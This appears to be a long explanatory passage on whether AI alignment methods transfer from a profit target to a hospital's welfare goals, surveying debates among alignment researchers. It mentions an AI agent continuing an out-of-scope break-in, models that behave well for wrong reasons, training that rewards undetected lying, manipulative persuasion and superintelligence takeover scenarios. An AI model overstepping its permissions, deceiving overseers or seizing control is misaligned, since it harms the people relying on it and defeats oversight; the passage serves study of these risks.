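Someone on MIRI's side replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model built into the AI could draw on everything the AI knows about the decision. The phone example shows that a short specification of a goal doesn't make an AI care about that goal. It doesn't refute Barnett's narrower point, since a hospital would gain a great deal from an ordinarily sensible judge that could review ten thousand decisions in an afternoon.

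Soares objects that matching an ordinary person's judgement is not enough, because he doubts that ordinary people can directly name concepts that would be safe to give a superintelligence. Very careful people might do it indirectly, by making the AI's goal whatever humans would find worth pursuing after thinking about it properly. Relying on a language model's representation of a human would be worse, because small errors in how it represents human reasoning could grow into large differences in the final goal.

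Another reader thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people say they value when asked, which both GPT-4 and a passer-by can report. MIRI's researchers meant what people would value after an idealised process of reflection. The hospital can mostly rely on the everyday meaning as long as doctors can overrule the AI. It would need something closer to MIRI's meaning if it gave a superintelligence permanent control of medicine.

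Defenders of MIRI's position also argue that values should be harder to instil than knowledge. When an AI has false beliefs, about economics for example, its plans fail and training corrects it. An AI with the wrong preferences may perform just as well as one with the right ones, because it can have its own reasons for doing what its developers want. An AI that has acquired half of human values is also under no special pressure to acquire the other half.

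Critics reply that training can also correct bad preferences. If a model has learned never to lie, developers can penalise it in the rare cases where lying is right, and their feedback can become more detailed as the model improves. This works where developers can recognise the mistake, but it cannot directly correct an AI that behaves well for the wrong reasons in every case they check. That can happen whether the target is profit or welfare. But the defenders add that complexity multiplies the difficulty of instilling preferences, so a simpler target is easier to instil. Someone can therefore believe that most of the problem is aiming an AI at any chosen target, and still expect the hospital's job to be harder than the company's.

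### How narrow the target is

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In a review, the philosopher William MacAskill criticised the argument that good goals are a narrow target among all possible goals. He wrote that most directions in which someone can fire a gun will miss the target, but that this is little evidence of how likely someone aiming at the target is to hit it. A critic replied that we can be confident of a miss if the weapon is a musket and the target is somewhere beyond the Moon.

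A toy calculation can separate the size of a target from the accuracy of the aim. Suppose possible goals are points on a line, and training produces a goal that is normally distributed around the intended one with standard deviation σ. The company accepts a result within 2 units of the intended point, but the hospital needs one within 1 unit because smaller errors matter when the goal is welfare.

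| Typical error (σ) | Chance of hitting profit | Chance of hitting welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | over 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 95% | 68% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 0.8% |

A method with very accurate aim transfers almost perfectly. If its aim is very poor, both projects nearly always fail, and choosing an easier target would barely help. The target matters most when the aim is between these extremes. The company could then succeed 95 times in 100 and call its method reliable, while the hospital, using the same method, would miss about a third of the time. The hospital could not tell this from the company's success rate alone, because a method with imprecise aim can still hit a wide target most of the time.

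Yudkowsky in effect places current methods in the bottom row. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger (2025) quotes Yudkowsky explaining why the book says little about an older worry, that an AI might acquire almost all human values but lack one or two, such as music and freedom. Yudkowsky thinks the technology is too crude to come that close. He expects an AI to get some values roughly right in training and then, in new situations, to pursue versions of them that are far from what anyone hoped.

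MacAskill is more optimistic, and calls current AIs misaligned, but not catastrophically. He expects people to work up to aligning a superintelligence by first aligning or controlling an AI slightly weaker than a human expert, then using its help with a slightly stronger one, and so on. In the table's terms, each generation would help keep σ small for the next.

Bensinger thinks that σ will grow instead. More capable AIs find options that nobody foresaw, so flaws that were harmless in a weak AI can determine how a strong one behaves. He compares the gradual approach to giving a general one new soldier a day to prevent a coup. However slowly the army grows, testing the general before he can seize power shows little about what he will do once he can. MacAskill replied that Bensinger himself calls today's alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant, and asked how anyone could be so sure that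 it will remain insufficient when AIs are helping with it. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at roughly 1–10%. Neither offers a measurement of how σ changes with capability, which would settle the matter.

MacAskill also suggests widening the target, because a superintelligence with the wrong goal, even one that wanted paperclips, might be safe to live with if it disliked risk and kept its promises. Bensinger answers that seizing control is sometimes the less risky choice, and that an AI is unlikely to value promises for their own sake once it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Even if MacAskill is right, developers would still need a method that reliably instils caution and honesty.

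### How well developers hit their own targets

Developers sometimes miss even the modest targets they set. In the Hugging Face break-in, one of OpenAI's agents continued the attack after writing that the attack was outside the intended scope. People can want an agent to stay within its permissions without first resolving a deep moral disagreement.

This gives Soares some support, because staying within scope is a far simpler target than human welfare. It is weaker evidence that the target makes no difference. Authorised scope can be hard to judge, since users rarely list everything they would object to, and a model may fail by misjudging what they would allow. But the agent in the break-in had judged this correctly, and Barnett's argument contains no remedy for an AI that judges correctly but does not act on its judgement.

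Bensinger sees a pattern in such failures, in which developers patch particular misbehaviour without understanding its cause, and it returns when the circumstances change. His example is a model that behaves as intended until users switch to Portuguese. Such a patch might not help the hospital, because it corrects one company's known failures and the hospital's AI would have different ones.

Barnett observed that even GPT-4 usually did what people meant, so present methods of aiming an AI are not hopeless. There is more doubt about whether they would work on stronger systems. Bensinger quotes OpenAI, which admitted in 2023 that it had no solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI, because training on human feedback relies on people being able to supervise the system. The hospital might reach this limit sooner than the company, because the hospital depends on clinicians' judgement,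 while the company can check its accounts.

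## The argument that safe conduct already requires human values

The company's accounts record what its AI earned, but not everything the AI changed while earning it. The owners would not want it to poison a river, or start a war to raise the price of steel, even if that made money. A powerful AI therefore has to avoid many outcomes that its target doesn't cover. In 2021, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that an AI can do this only if it already has human values, and that developers therefore cannot make it safe first and supply the values afterwards.

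Armstrong contrasts two pathways. In the first, researchers solve the general alignment problem of getting a powerful AI to do anything safely, then direct the AI toward human values. In the second, which he favours, they have to aim at human values from the start. If he is right, the hospital should care less about how well the company's AI pursued profit than about how much the company's engineers taught it about people.

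### The strawberry task

Armstrong's example of the first pathway is a task that Yudkowsky proposed. An AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. Nobody can yet copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI would have to invent the technology.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares explains what success would show. Copying a strawberry's cells takes great capability. If the AI copies a strawberry and not something else, its developers can direct it. If it then stops, it is corrigible, which roughly means that it keeps its impact low and lets people correct it or shut it down. Soares adds that the AI might instead be "really well aligned to a delicate human intuitive notion of inaction". This is close to Armstrong's position, because it allows that "doing nothing" may be a human concept the AI has to learn.

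The diamond maximizer does not face this last requirement because it never has to stop. This is partly why MIRI's researchers consider it the easier problem.

The task resembles what Soares wants from the first very powerful AIs. He thinks human values are far too difficult a goal for them, especially if their developers are short of time. He would give them simple, limited goals that, if achieved, would end the period of greatest danger, and leave the long-term future to a process that can reliably aim minds at the right thing. In Armstrong's version, once an AI had passed the strawberry test, people might tell it to work out what certain moral philosophers would conclude if they thought for a thousand years, and then do that.

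Armstrong agrees that an AI that passed would usually be aligned, provided that it wasn't pretending and that it had been able to reshape the world but chose not to. But he denies that developers could get such an AI without having already aligned it with human values.

### Why side effects bring in values

His argument has four steps:

1. A powerful AI that nobody has confined will affect the world. It may order materials, people will react to the news that it exists, and even tiny physical disturbances can eventually change the weather.
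2. People want it to have no large or dangerous effects.
3. Which effects are large or dangerous, in the sense that matters here, depends on what people value.
4. So the AI needs information about human values to avoid those effects, and a method that leaves values out cannot make it safe.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Armstrong supports with an example about planetary orbits. An AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably alter the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the AI measures its impact by the mass it displaces, killing every human would be trivial by comparison, because all living people together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. An AI that tried to minimise displaced mass might therefore kill everyone if that helped it correct the orbits.

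Other physical measures would have the same problem. Anything the AI does will change who meets whom and which children are born, and hardly anyone would call that damage. But if the AI built tiny robots to gather materials for its strawberry, it would have to decide who could use them afterwards. Giving them to one person rather than another might make almost no physical difference and still determine who rules a country.

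A commenter thought Armstrong had understated the difficulty. The commenter argued that people leave the weather to luck because they can't control it, and would care very much if they could steer a hurricane away from a city. A strong AI might find that running a fan for a few minutes would make an apple fall from a table, but only by causing a hurricane somewhere else. It would then have to weigh consequences that no human assistant has to consider. Armstrong agreed, but said people would still be mostly indifferent to a change that kept the general pattern, such as the same weather arriving six days late.

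Armstrong's argument is strong against attempts to make an AI safe in the abstract, for example by having it minimise its total impact. Another commenter pointed out that the argument does not rule out a method that can align an AI with any values its developers supply, because they could supply human ones. Some parts of such a method may have little to do with human values. For example, an AI has to learn to look where someone is pointing and not at the finger, whether the person is pointing at a diamond or at a patient. But the argument does rule out perfecting the whole method on a target with no human values in it and expecting the resulting AI to be safe.

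### Model splintering

Even an AI that has learned what people value today will face situations that people's concepts were not made for. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where features that used to occur together no longer do, so the old concept no longer determines what to do.

Medicine faced this problem when ventilators came into use. Until then, a person whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and their heart stopped too, so doctors could use any of these signs to tell that a patient had died. A ventilator could keep the heart beating after the brain had permanently failed. An AI trained only on older records could not have learned from them which sign mattered. People had to decide which one should define death, and some still disagree.

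When a concept splinters, people may not yet have an answer for the AI to learn. The hospital AI that learned to favour early discharge was a different case, because the doctors knew all along that they wanted recovery and the AI had learned the wrong thing.

Armstrong thinks a powerful AI will cause many such situations, so it must be able to estimate their value, if only to avoid them. He also thinks this skill, which he later called value extrapolation, would be almost enough for alignment when combined with some basic information about human values. The company's engineers may have some practice at it, for instance if they taught their AI whether a free trial counts as a sale. But accountants could answer that with a rule, and knowing how they extended the concept of a sale would not tell an AI how doctors should extend the concept of death.

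### How much an AI has to know

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepts that "dangerous" depends on human values, but considers this a weak conclusion. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 already contained a great deal of information about human values, possibly more than he has himself, and developers would have to try very hard to keep such information out of a superintelligence. But this doesn't mean developers must build in all of human values. Shah wants an AI that acts as a well-motivated person would when working on someone else's behalf. A good personal assistant needs to know something about her employer's values, but doesn't need a theory that covers every exotic philosophical case.

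Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, makes a similar point with two sets of instructions. In the first, Alice asks her assistant to help as much as possible while being very sure to avoid anything she would regard as catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. Byrnes thinks this is basically doable. In the second, she asks the assistant to turn her preferences into a mathematical function and take whatever actions maximise it, however bizarre the situation. He thinks this is very hard and much more likely to end in disaster if either of them makes a mistake.

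Armstrong replied that even an AI that could safely make a cup of tea would need so much information about human preferences that it "may as well be fully aligned". Byrnes suspected that Armstrong was imagining a long list of things Alice cares about, with each item taking the developers the same amount of effort. If caution required 900,000 items and full alignment required a million, settling for caution would save the developers only a tenth of the work, so they might as well finish the list.

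Byrnes doubts that the effort grows in this way. He expects an AI could form a decent concept of what people widely regard as normal and uncontroversial by watching a lot of YouTube videos. The developers would then have to make the AI want to act within that concept, a step they would do once. More complicated norms would require the AI to watch more videos but wouldn't make the developers' step harder. Learning all the quirks of one person's preferences would take much more.

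This helps the hospital, since a ward's unwritten rules could be far more complicated than a sales office's without being harder to instil. But instilling either set could still be very hard, even if the difficulty doesn't grow with complexity. Soares considers the hard part to be making an AI want to stay within any concept at all, and Byrnes himself treats this as a research problem separate from choosing the concept.

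In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith argues more recently that safe conduct requires less than fully human values. He accepts that an AI would need almost exactly the right values if people let it shape the whole future without correction. But he wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions safely, and he thinks what matters most for this is that they refuse to do things like deceive people or resist shutdown. Such an AI doesn't have to want the same long-term outcomes as people, and its reasons for refusing may be quite alien. He compares it to image-recognition software, which can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes no person would.

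Carlsmith also observes that today's models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean very early, because developers first train them on human writing. He thinks this makes such concepts more likely to shape the models' motives, but concedes that a model could understand them without being motivated by them. Alien motives would also make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, and an AI with long-term goals of its own might look for harmful plans that its rules don't cover.

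Armstrong had raised a similar worry about Byrnes's proposal. An AI might make a video to persuade someone to do something reasonable, but choose a colour scheme that hypnotises that particular viewer. Both the video and its result would look normal to an observer. Byrnes agreed that an AI trained to get good marks from human judges would probably learn to appear helpful, and said he had a different approach in mind.

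### Restraint and benevolence

Critics of the strawberry task exposed an ambiguity in what it means to "have" human values. One suspected that an AI with good values would fail the test, because about 1.8 people die every second and an AI that cared about them would not stop after putting down the plate. Yet Armstrong believes that only an AI aligned with human values could pass.

Both can be partly right. To pass, an AI must know what people care about and avoid damaging it, but it must not want to promote human welfare so much that it keeps working. Armstrong's argument supports a need for restraint, but not for benevolence. A hospital with such an AI could trust it not to hurt anyone, but would still have to make it want patients to get better.

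One commenter suggested that restraint may need less knowledge, because a morally neutral effect might be easier to recognise than an improvement. Armstrong answered that almost every action has both good and bad effects, so even an AI that aims only to be harmless has to weigh them against each other.

Others doubt that restraint is easier to teach than human values. A researcher commenting on Soares's essay argues that corrigibility is not a very natural property and that nobody has defined it well, even informally. The researcher would have the AI learn its user's preferences directly, and expects this to be easier than combining a narrow task with corrigibility, though MIRI believes the opposite. The critic who mentioned the deaths thinks it would be far easier to build an AI that fills the future with dogs than one that copies a strawberry and stops, because we know that minds can come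 to care about dogs. If so, we could infer little about the hospital's chances from a failure at the strawberry task.

### Whether the AI can simply ask

Shah would handle most gaps in an AI's knowledge by having it defer to people. Armstrong had asked Byrnes what an AI should do if its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people adopt, and either would lead to a world unlike any we know. Shah said that in this case the AI should describe both options to the person in charge, give true and useful information about the consequences, and ask which to choose. If it can predict that the answer will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask how the person wants to be asked. If that doesn't help, it can choose at random or take an average. When there is no time to ask, it should make its best guess.

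Surgeons already face a simple form of this problem. They can tell a patient that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 out of 100 die, and some patients will decide differently depending on which they hear. An AI that knew which wording would persuade a patient could get her to sign a consent form for almost anything. Under Shah's proposal, the AI would ask her beforehand how she wants to hear about risks.

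Armstrong objects that an AI must already understand human values well to ask good questions. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but not if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. A duty to ask also wouldn't restrain an AI that cared about nothing else, because it could fill the universe with imitation humans who always gave it feedback. He concludes that Shah's proposal depends heavily on the phrase "well-motivated".

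A commenter replied that a person who wanted to help could meet these demands even when working for an alien, and that she would make mistakes but probably not catastrophic ones. Armstrong thought she would first need to understand how the alien's mind works, or she would project human assumptions onto everything it said. The commenter agreed, and said she would learn this first and be very cautious until she had. The remaining disagreement was fairly narrow. Armstrong accepts that an AI can be aligned without knowing all of human values, as long as it knows enough to deduce the rest when needed, but he doubts that rules for asking questions would be enough by themselves.

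Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical side of alignment, gave Shah several cases in which deferring might not protect people:

- *Persuasion*: a friend sends you a new moral argument, but a hostile AI may be manipulating your friend. Shah's AI would warn you and then respect your decision. Dai replied that people who read such messages could fall under someone else's control, while people who refused them would be cut off from moral discussion with everyone else.
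- *Value lock-in*: you ask your AI to make you more faithful to a religion or cause. Shah did not mind if a few people fixed bad values in place, as long as the vast majority did not. Dai expected the practice to spread, because people would gain status in their group by showing loyalty.
- *Threats*: someone says they will create a vast amount of simulated suffering unless you hand over most of your resources. Shah hoped that laws could prevent this. Dai thought such laws would have to be very intrusive, since people could carry out the threat inside their own computers.

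Shah then said he had meant to cover only failures in which the AI doesn't know what someone wants. For example, an AI might inject you with heroin because it predicts that you will want more afterwards, or guess that you would rather stay on Earth and make it impossible for you to leave. When someone threatens you, you know that you don't want them to carry out the threat, and the problem is how to respond. Dai answered, and Shah agreed, that uncertainty about your own values makes you easier to threaten. If you knew that preventing suffering did not outweigh everything else, a threat to cause suffering would influence you less.

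They still disagreed about how much these cases matter. Shah guessed, using numbers he called "very fake", that alignment failure was about 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to be an existential problem. Dai put the ratio between 1 and 5. Neither had data, but how much a hospital would gain from an AI that defers depends on whose estimate is closer. If Dai is right, patients' answers could become unreliable even while the AI does exactly what Shah asks of it.

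### From diamonds, a ruler or profit to patients

If safe conduct requires some human values, how well an alignment method transfers to a new target will depend on how much its first target involved people. Suppose one team has built an AI that maximizes diamonds, and another has built an AI that carries out a tyrant's wishes. Diamonds are harmless in themselves, but a hospital that wants its own AI may still do better to hire the tyrant's engineers.

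The diamond team could have succeeded even if its AI killed everyone, so the team never had to work out which side effects people would hate. An AI built from a pretrained language model would already contain a good deal of knowledge about people, but the engineers would have no practice in making it act on that knowledge. Soares could fairly answer that the engineers had still solved the hardest part, but the hospital would have to work out how to make its own AI safe for patients.

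The ruler's AI has to interpret vague orders and foresee what he would regard as a disaster. It has to know when to ask him a question and how to ask it without choosing his answer for him. Shah's assistant needs the same abilities, and the hospital could use them for patients and doctors. If Byrnes is right that one person's quirks are harder to convey than common norms, serving the ruler closely may even have been the harder job. But his engineers have never had to handle conflicts between people, such as two patients who want the same bed. They may also have taught the AI to ignore everyone's suffering except his, so the hospital would do better to have them train a new AI.

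The company's AI could resemble either of these, depending on how its engineers stopped it from making money in ways the owners would have hated. They might have put a price on each harm, such as the expected fine for polluting a river, and had the AI subtract it from profit. That would help the hospital very little, because a patient who suffers but never sues would cost nothing. Or they might have taught the AI to judge what people would accept, and to stop and ask when it wasn't sure. The hospital could use most of that training, but not the habit of stopping. Byrnes warns against letting an AI that does nothing when in doubt run anything where delay is dangerous, such as a car or an electric grid. Delay is also dangerous in an intensive care ward, where a patient whose heart has stopped can't wait for the AI to get an answer.

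## How the form and complexity of values limit a method

An AI that subtracts expected fines from profit treats any harm as acceptable if the gain is large enough. But many people believe that a patient has a right to refuse an operation, and that operating without her consent would be wrong even if it did more good than harm. Gabriel doubts the simple thesis partly because a leading way of training AI suits values that people can add up and trade off better than it suits rights and duties.

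### Rights, duties and "good enough"

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much total reward as possible. Gabriel points out that act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, has the same structure. Maximizing profit does too, so if engineers could measure happiness, they could replace profit with happiness and leave the rest of the training unchanged.

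He sees a worse fit with two other kinds of value. One is the idea that people should have enough of something. A hospital might want its AI to show patients enough respect, but an AI that maximised respect might become too deferential to give unwelcome advice. The other is rights, which rule out some actions even when they would raise the total.

The obvious way to include a right in an AI's values is to penalise violations. Suppose the AI earns 1 point for each healthy year it adds and loses 100 points if it operates on someone who has refused. If it estimates a 1% chance that a patient has withdrawn her consent, the expected penalty is only 1 point, so it will operate to gain 2 healthy years. The engineers could raise the penalty to a million points. But then a 1-in-10,000 chance of having misread a consent form would carry an expected penalty of 100 points, and the AI would turn away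 patients who badly want their operations, whereas a human surgeon would check the form carefully and then operate.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain why numbers fit some moral ideas better than others. Things can be good or bad to different degrees, or neither, whereas every action is either right or wrong, without degrees. A reward is a number, so it is more like a judgement of how good something is than of whether it is permissible. They also distinguish doing the right thing from responding well to the reasons for it. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders to look generous does the right thing for a poor reason, but a reward for donations would treat her the same as someone who wants to save lives.

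Engineers can handle some duties by removing forbidden actions before the AI compares the rest. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) describes this approach, turning utilitarian aims into reward functions and duties into limits that no gain can outweigh. The approach would work for the duty to get consent if the AI could reliably tell which operations lack it. When two duties conflict, though, it would not help, as when a doctor must either break a patient's confidence or leave somebody else in danger.

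Researchers also have techniques for "good enough" standards. Gabriel mentions quantilizers, a design from MIRI's researchers that can make an agent indifferent between outcomes in a top tier. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes work from 2025 that lets an agent pursue goals such as keeping a running total within a range. A hospital could want this for a patient's dose of a drug. So the company's engineers could probably build an AI with such a standard, but they would have to learn methods they had never needed for maximising profit.

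### Models trained on written principles

Gabriel made his argument before developers began to train models on constitutions, and it applies less directly to such models. A constitution can include the rule "Never help to operate on a patient who has refused" without anyone having to assign it a number of points. It can also set a standard of sufficient respect or rank one rule above another. The model that judges draft answers can consider the conduct itself, the reasons given for it and its likely results. Gabriel also thought Kantian theories would be hard to implement because an agent would have to understand what a reason is, which was beyond most AI systems in 2020. Current language models can at least discuss reasons competently.

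The difficulty returns when developers use the judgements to train the model, because reinforcement learning still needs a score and still favours whatever scores highest on average. For example, a judge might give an honest answer 8 out of 10, and a flattering lie 10 if it misses the lie and 0 if it detects it. If it detects one lie in ten, lying scores 9 on average, so training will encourage lying even though the constitution absolutely forbids it.

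Knoks and Slavkovik object that an agent trained on human feedback may behave less well in new environments, and that it can justify a decision only by saying that it maximised the reward. The second objection seems too strong for a language model, which can cite the principle that applies, although the reason it cites may not be what produced its answer. The first is harder to dismiss. Gabriel worried that engineers might struggle to specify rights and guarantee that an AI respects them. Written principles help a lot with specifying rights but don't guarantee that the AI will respect them.

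### Tasks that a reward cannot express

Gabriel's objection is informal, but researchers have proved that some tasks are impossible to convey through a common kind of reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine that Alice has a task in mind and wants to design a reward that will make Bob, a learning agent, carry it out. She may only use a Markov reward, which depends on the current situation, the action and perhaps the situation that follows, but not on anything earlier. Her task can take one of three forms:

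- *A set of acceptable policies*: she divides all the ways Bob could behave into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
- *An ordering of policies*: she ranks ways of behaving, for example as great, good or bad, and may leave some unranked.
- *An ordering of trajectories*: she ranks particular sequences of situations and actions, so she can care about how Bob reaches a goal as well as whether he does.

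For each form, at least one environment has a task that no Markov reward can capture. In one example, Bob moves between two situations that offer the same two actions, and Alice wants him to take a different action in each situation.

A hospital could face the same problem with its rota. Every day, its AI chooses either Dr Ahmed or Dr Brown to be on call for the day shift, and then chooses one of them for the night shift. The hospital doesn't mind who works at night as long as they take one shift each. Write D for the reward in the day and N for the reward at night, with A or B for the surgeon. The four possible rotas are then worth:

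| Day | Night | Fair? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Brown | Yes | D(A) + N(B) |
| Brown | Ahmed | Yes | D(B) + N(A) |
| Ahmed | Ahmed | No | D(A) + N(A) |
| Brown | Brown | No | D(B) + N(B) |

The values of the two fair rotas add up to D(A) + D(B) + N(A) + N(B), and so do the values of the two unfair ones. If each fair rota is worth 10, the unfair rotas must together be worth 20, so at least one of them is worth 10 or more. No choice of the four rewards can make both fair rotas better than both unfair ones.

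The Markov reward fails because it scores each shift without regard to the other, while fairness depends on how the two shifts compare. Other duties also depend on how events relate, such as keeping yesterday's promise or treating two similar patients alike. Most of a company's profit does not, because each sale adds to the total regardless of what happened before.

The engineers can easily fix this case by adding who worked the day shift to the AI's description of the current situation, and rewarding the AI when the night surgeon is someone else. But they have to know which parts of the past matter. If they record everything, the number of possible histories grows very quickly, and 30 choices between two surgeons produce more than a billion. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable thing to learn.

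Another remedy is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same situation, some combination of Markov rewards characterises that set. The hospital could count Ahmed's shifts and Brown's shifts separately and require at least one of each. Replacing rewards with logical rules would remove some limits but add others. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that Markov rewards and linear temporal logic, a language for rules about what must always or eventually happen, can each express orderings of policies that the other can't.

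To measure how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most of which had four situations and three actions. In nearly all their tests, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. The share of sets that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Impossible tasks are therefore not rare among random sets, but random sets may not resemble the tasks that people want done.

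Two other results from Abel and colleagues bear on whether a method will work in a new place. First, a task can sometimes be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. A reward that produces the right conduct on a surgical ward might therefore need changes for intensive care, even though the hospital wants the same thing in both. Second, there is an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The engineers could take that procedure from the company to the hospital, but it requires a complete list of the possible situations, which neither workplace could supply.

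Second, two policies earn the same reward if they differ only in a situation the agent never reaches, a case that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses. This matters especially if the hospital wants its AI to be compassionate. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) treat compassion as a standing disposition, which depends on what an agent would do across many different circumstances. Two AIs could earn identical rewards in every ordinary year even though only one would treat patients kindly in an epidemic.

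*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* identifies exactly which preferences a reward can represent in a more general setting. As Abel and Ho summarise it, the preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth about how they treat time. One of the four, continuity, makes Gabriel's concern about rights precise. Under this axiom, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they must value some gamble between A and C exactly as much as B. A person who would accept no chance of a serious rights violation, however large the benefit, breaks the axiom. A hospital can hold few values this absolutely, because every operation carries some risk of death.

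### Separating values from mistakes

If the hospital can't write down its values, the engineers might try to learn them from what doctors and patients do. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by looking for the reward that would explain their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough, even if the AI has observed enough of it to predict every action perfectly.

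They represent a person as a pair. The reward function is what she wants, and the planner is the way she turns her wants into actions, including all her mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose a surgeon sends patients home early every Friday. At least four pairs would explain this:

- She wants her patients to recover but underestimates the dangers of a weekend at home.
- She wants a quiet weekend and plans well for it.
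- She wants nothing and follows a habit.
- She wants her patients to suffer, but always does the opposite of what would achieve her aims.

All four pairs predict the same behaviour, so watching her on more Fridays will not show which is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function can fit any behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. If an AI knew only the behaviour, then whatever it did, its shortfall under some possible reward function would be at least half the worst possible shortfall.

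Preferring the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit the evidence equally well, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward. Some of the shortest programs contain little more than a description of the person's actions, plus a statement that she wants nothing or that she wants to do exactly what she does. The explanation that the surgeon is malicious is also about as simple as the explanation that she means well but makes mistakes, because a program can turn one into the other by reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner.

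A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a buyer's values would have to include the size of the error in each price. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported by examples. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one.

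People interpret each other fairly well because they share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and no amount of observation can supply them. An AI that learns values needs such assumptions too, and the right ones depend on whose values it is learning.

The company's engineers could have assumed that its managers want to make money and that any decision that loses money is a mistake, which would be accurate enough for many business decisions. In the hospital, a woman with cancer refuses a third round of chemotherapy. She may have misunderstood her chances, or she may prefer to spend her last months at home. An AI that treats every refusal of life-extending treatment as a mistake would try to override her in both cases. If it assumed that patients never make mistakes, it would leave a misunderstanding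 uncorrected. The same learning software would run in both workplaces, but for the hospital the engineers would have to replace the assumption that made it useful at the company.

Language models make this less of a problem in practice, because they can pick up the usual assumptions from human writing. The proof still applies, because treating people's words as sincere evidence of their values is itself an assumption. Learning from human writing also works best where people agree, and they disagree a good deal about when a dying patient's refusal is a mistake. People's reports of their own values can also change with the order of the questions.

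### What a proxy leaves out

Even when people know what they value, they may tell the AI only part of it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several features of the world, with limited resources forcing trade-offs between them. The AI maximises a proxy that omits some of these features. If its optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum, because the AI can keep raising the proxy by moving resources from omitted features to included ones.

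Whether that is bad depends on who is judging. Suppose a hospital has 12 nurses, some of whom can split their time. It assigns *a* of them to surgery, *b* to scans and *c* to sitting with dying patients, which it cannot bill for. Each activity has diminishing returns, with *x* nurses producing a value of √x. The AI's proxy is √a + √b.

The AI assigns 6 nurses to surgery, 6 to scans and none to care of the dying, for a proxy score of 2√6, or about 4.90. No other arrangement would be better for an owner who cares only about the first two activities. Someone who values all three also gets 4.90, but would have got 3√4, or 6, with 4 nurses in each activity. The same AI is therefore perfectly aligned with the first target but loses about 18% of the available value under the second.

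The loss can be far worse if value falls more steeply as care runs short, as it does when natural logarithms replace the square roots. The proxy is then ln a + ln b, and the full value is ln a + ln b + ln c. The table shows what happens as the AI gradually moves nurses from dying patients to surgery and scans in equal numbers.

| Nurses with the dying (*c*) | Proxy, square roots | Full value, square roots | Proxy, logarithms | Full value, logarithms |
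|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.01 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 3.58 | −1.02 |
| 0.0001 | 4.90 | 4.91 | 3.58 | −5.63 |
| approaching 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 | 3.58 | falls without limit |

With logarithms, the step from 0.01 nurses to 0.0001 raises the proxy by less than 0.002 and lowers the full value by 4.6. A weak optimiser might stop before making such a small gain, but a strong one would continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually causes arbitrarily large losses if two conditions hold. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to cause such losses.

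The company's success therefore shows that its proxy covered what the owner cared about, but not that the engineers know how to prevent losses when a proxy is incomplete, since they may never have had to.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to stop the AI from changing anything that the proxy omits. If 4 nurses had started with the dying, they would have stayed there. The other is to let people replace the proxy regularly, provided that the AI wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for them to react. Combining the two can reach the best outcome. If the hospital starts with 8 nurses in surgery, 2 on scans and 2 with the dying, it can first ask the AI to balance surgery and scans while leaving care of the dying alone, which gives 5, 5 and 2. It can then ask the AI to balance surgery and care of the dying while leaving scans alone, which gives 3.5, 5 and 3.5.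 Repeating such steps brings the numbers closer to 4, 4 and 4. However, somebody has to notice that too few nurses are with the dying and ask for the second step.

### Profit is easier to measure than welfare

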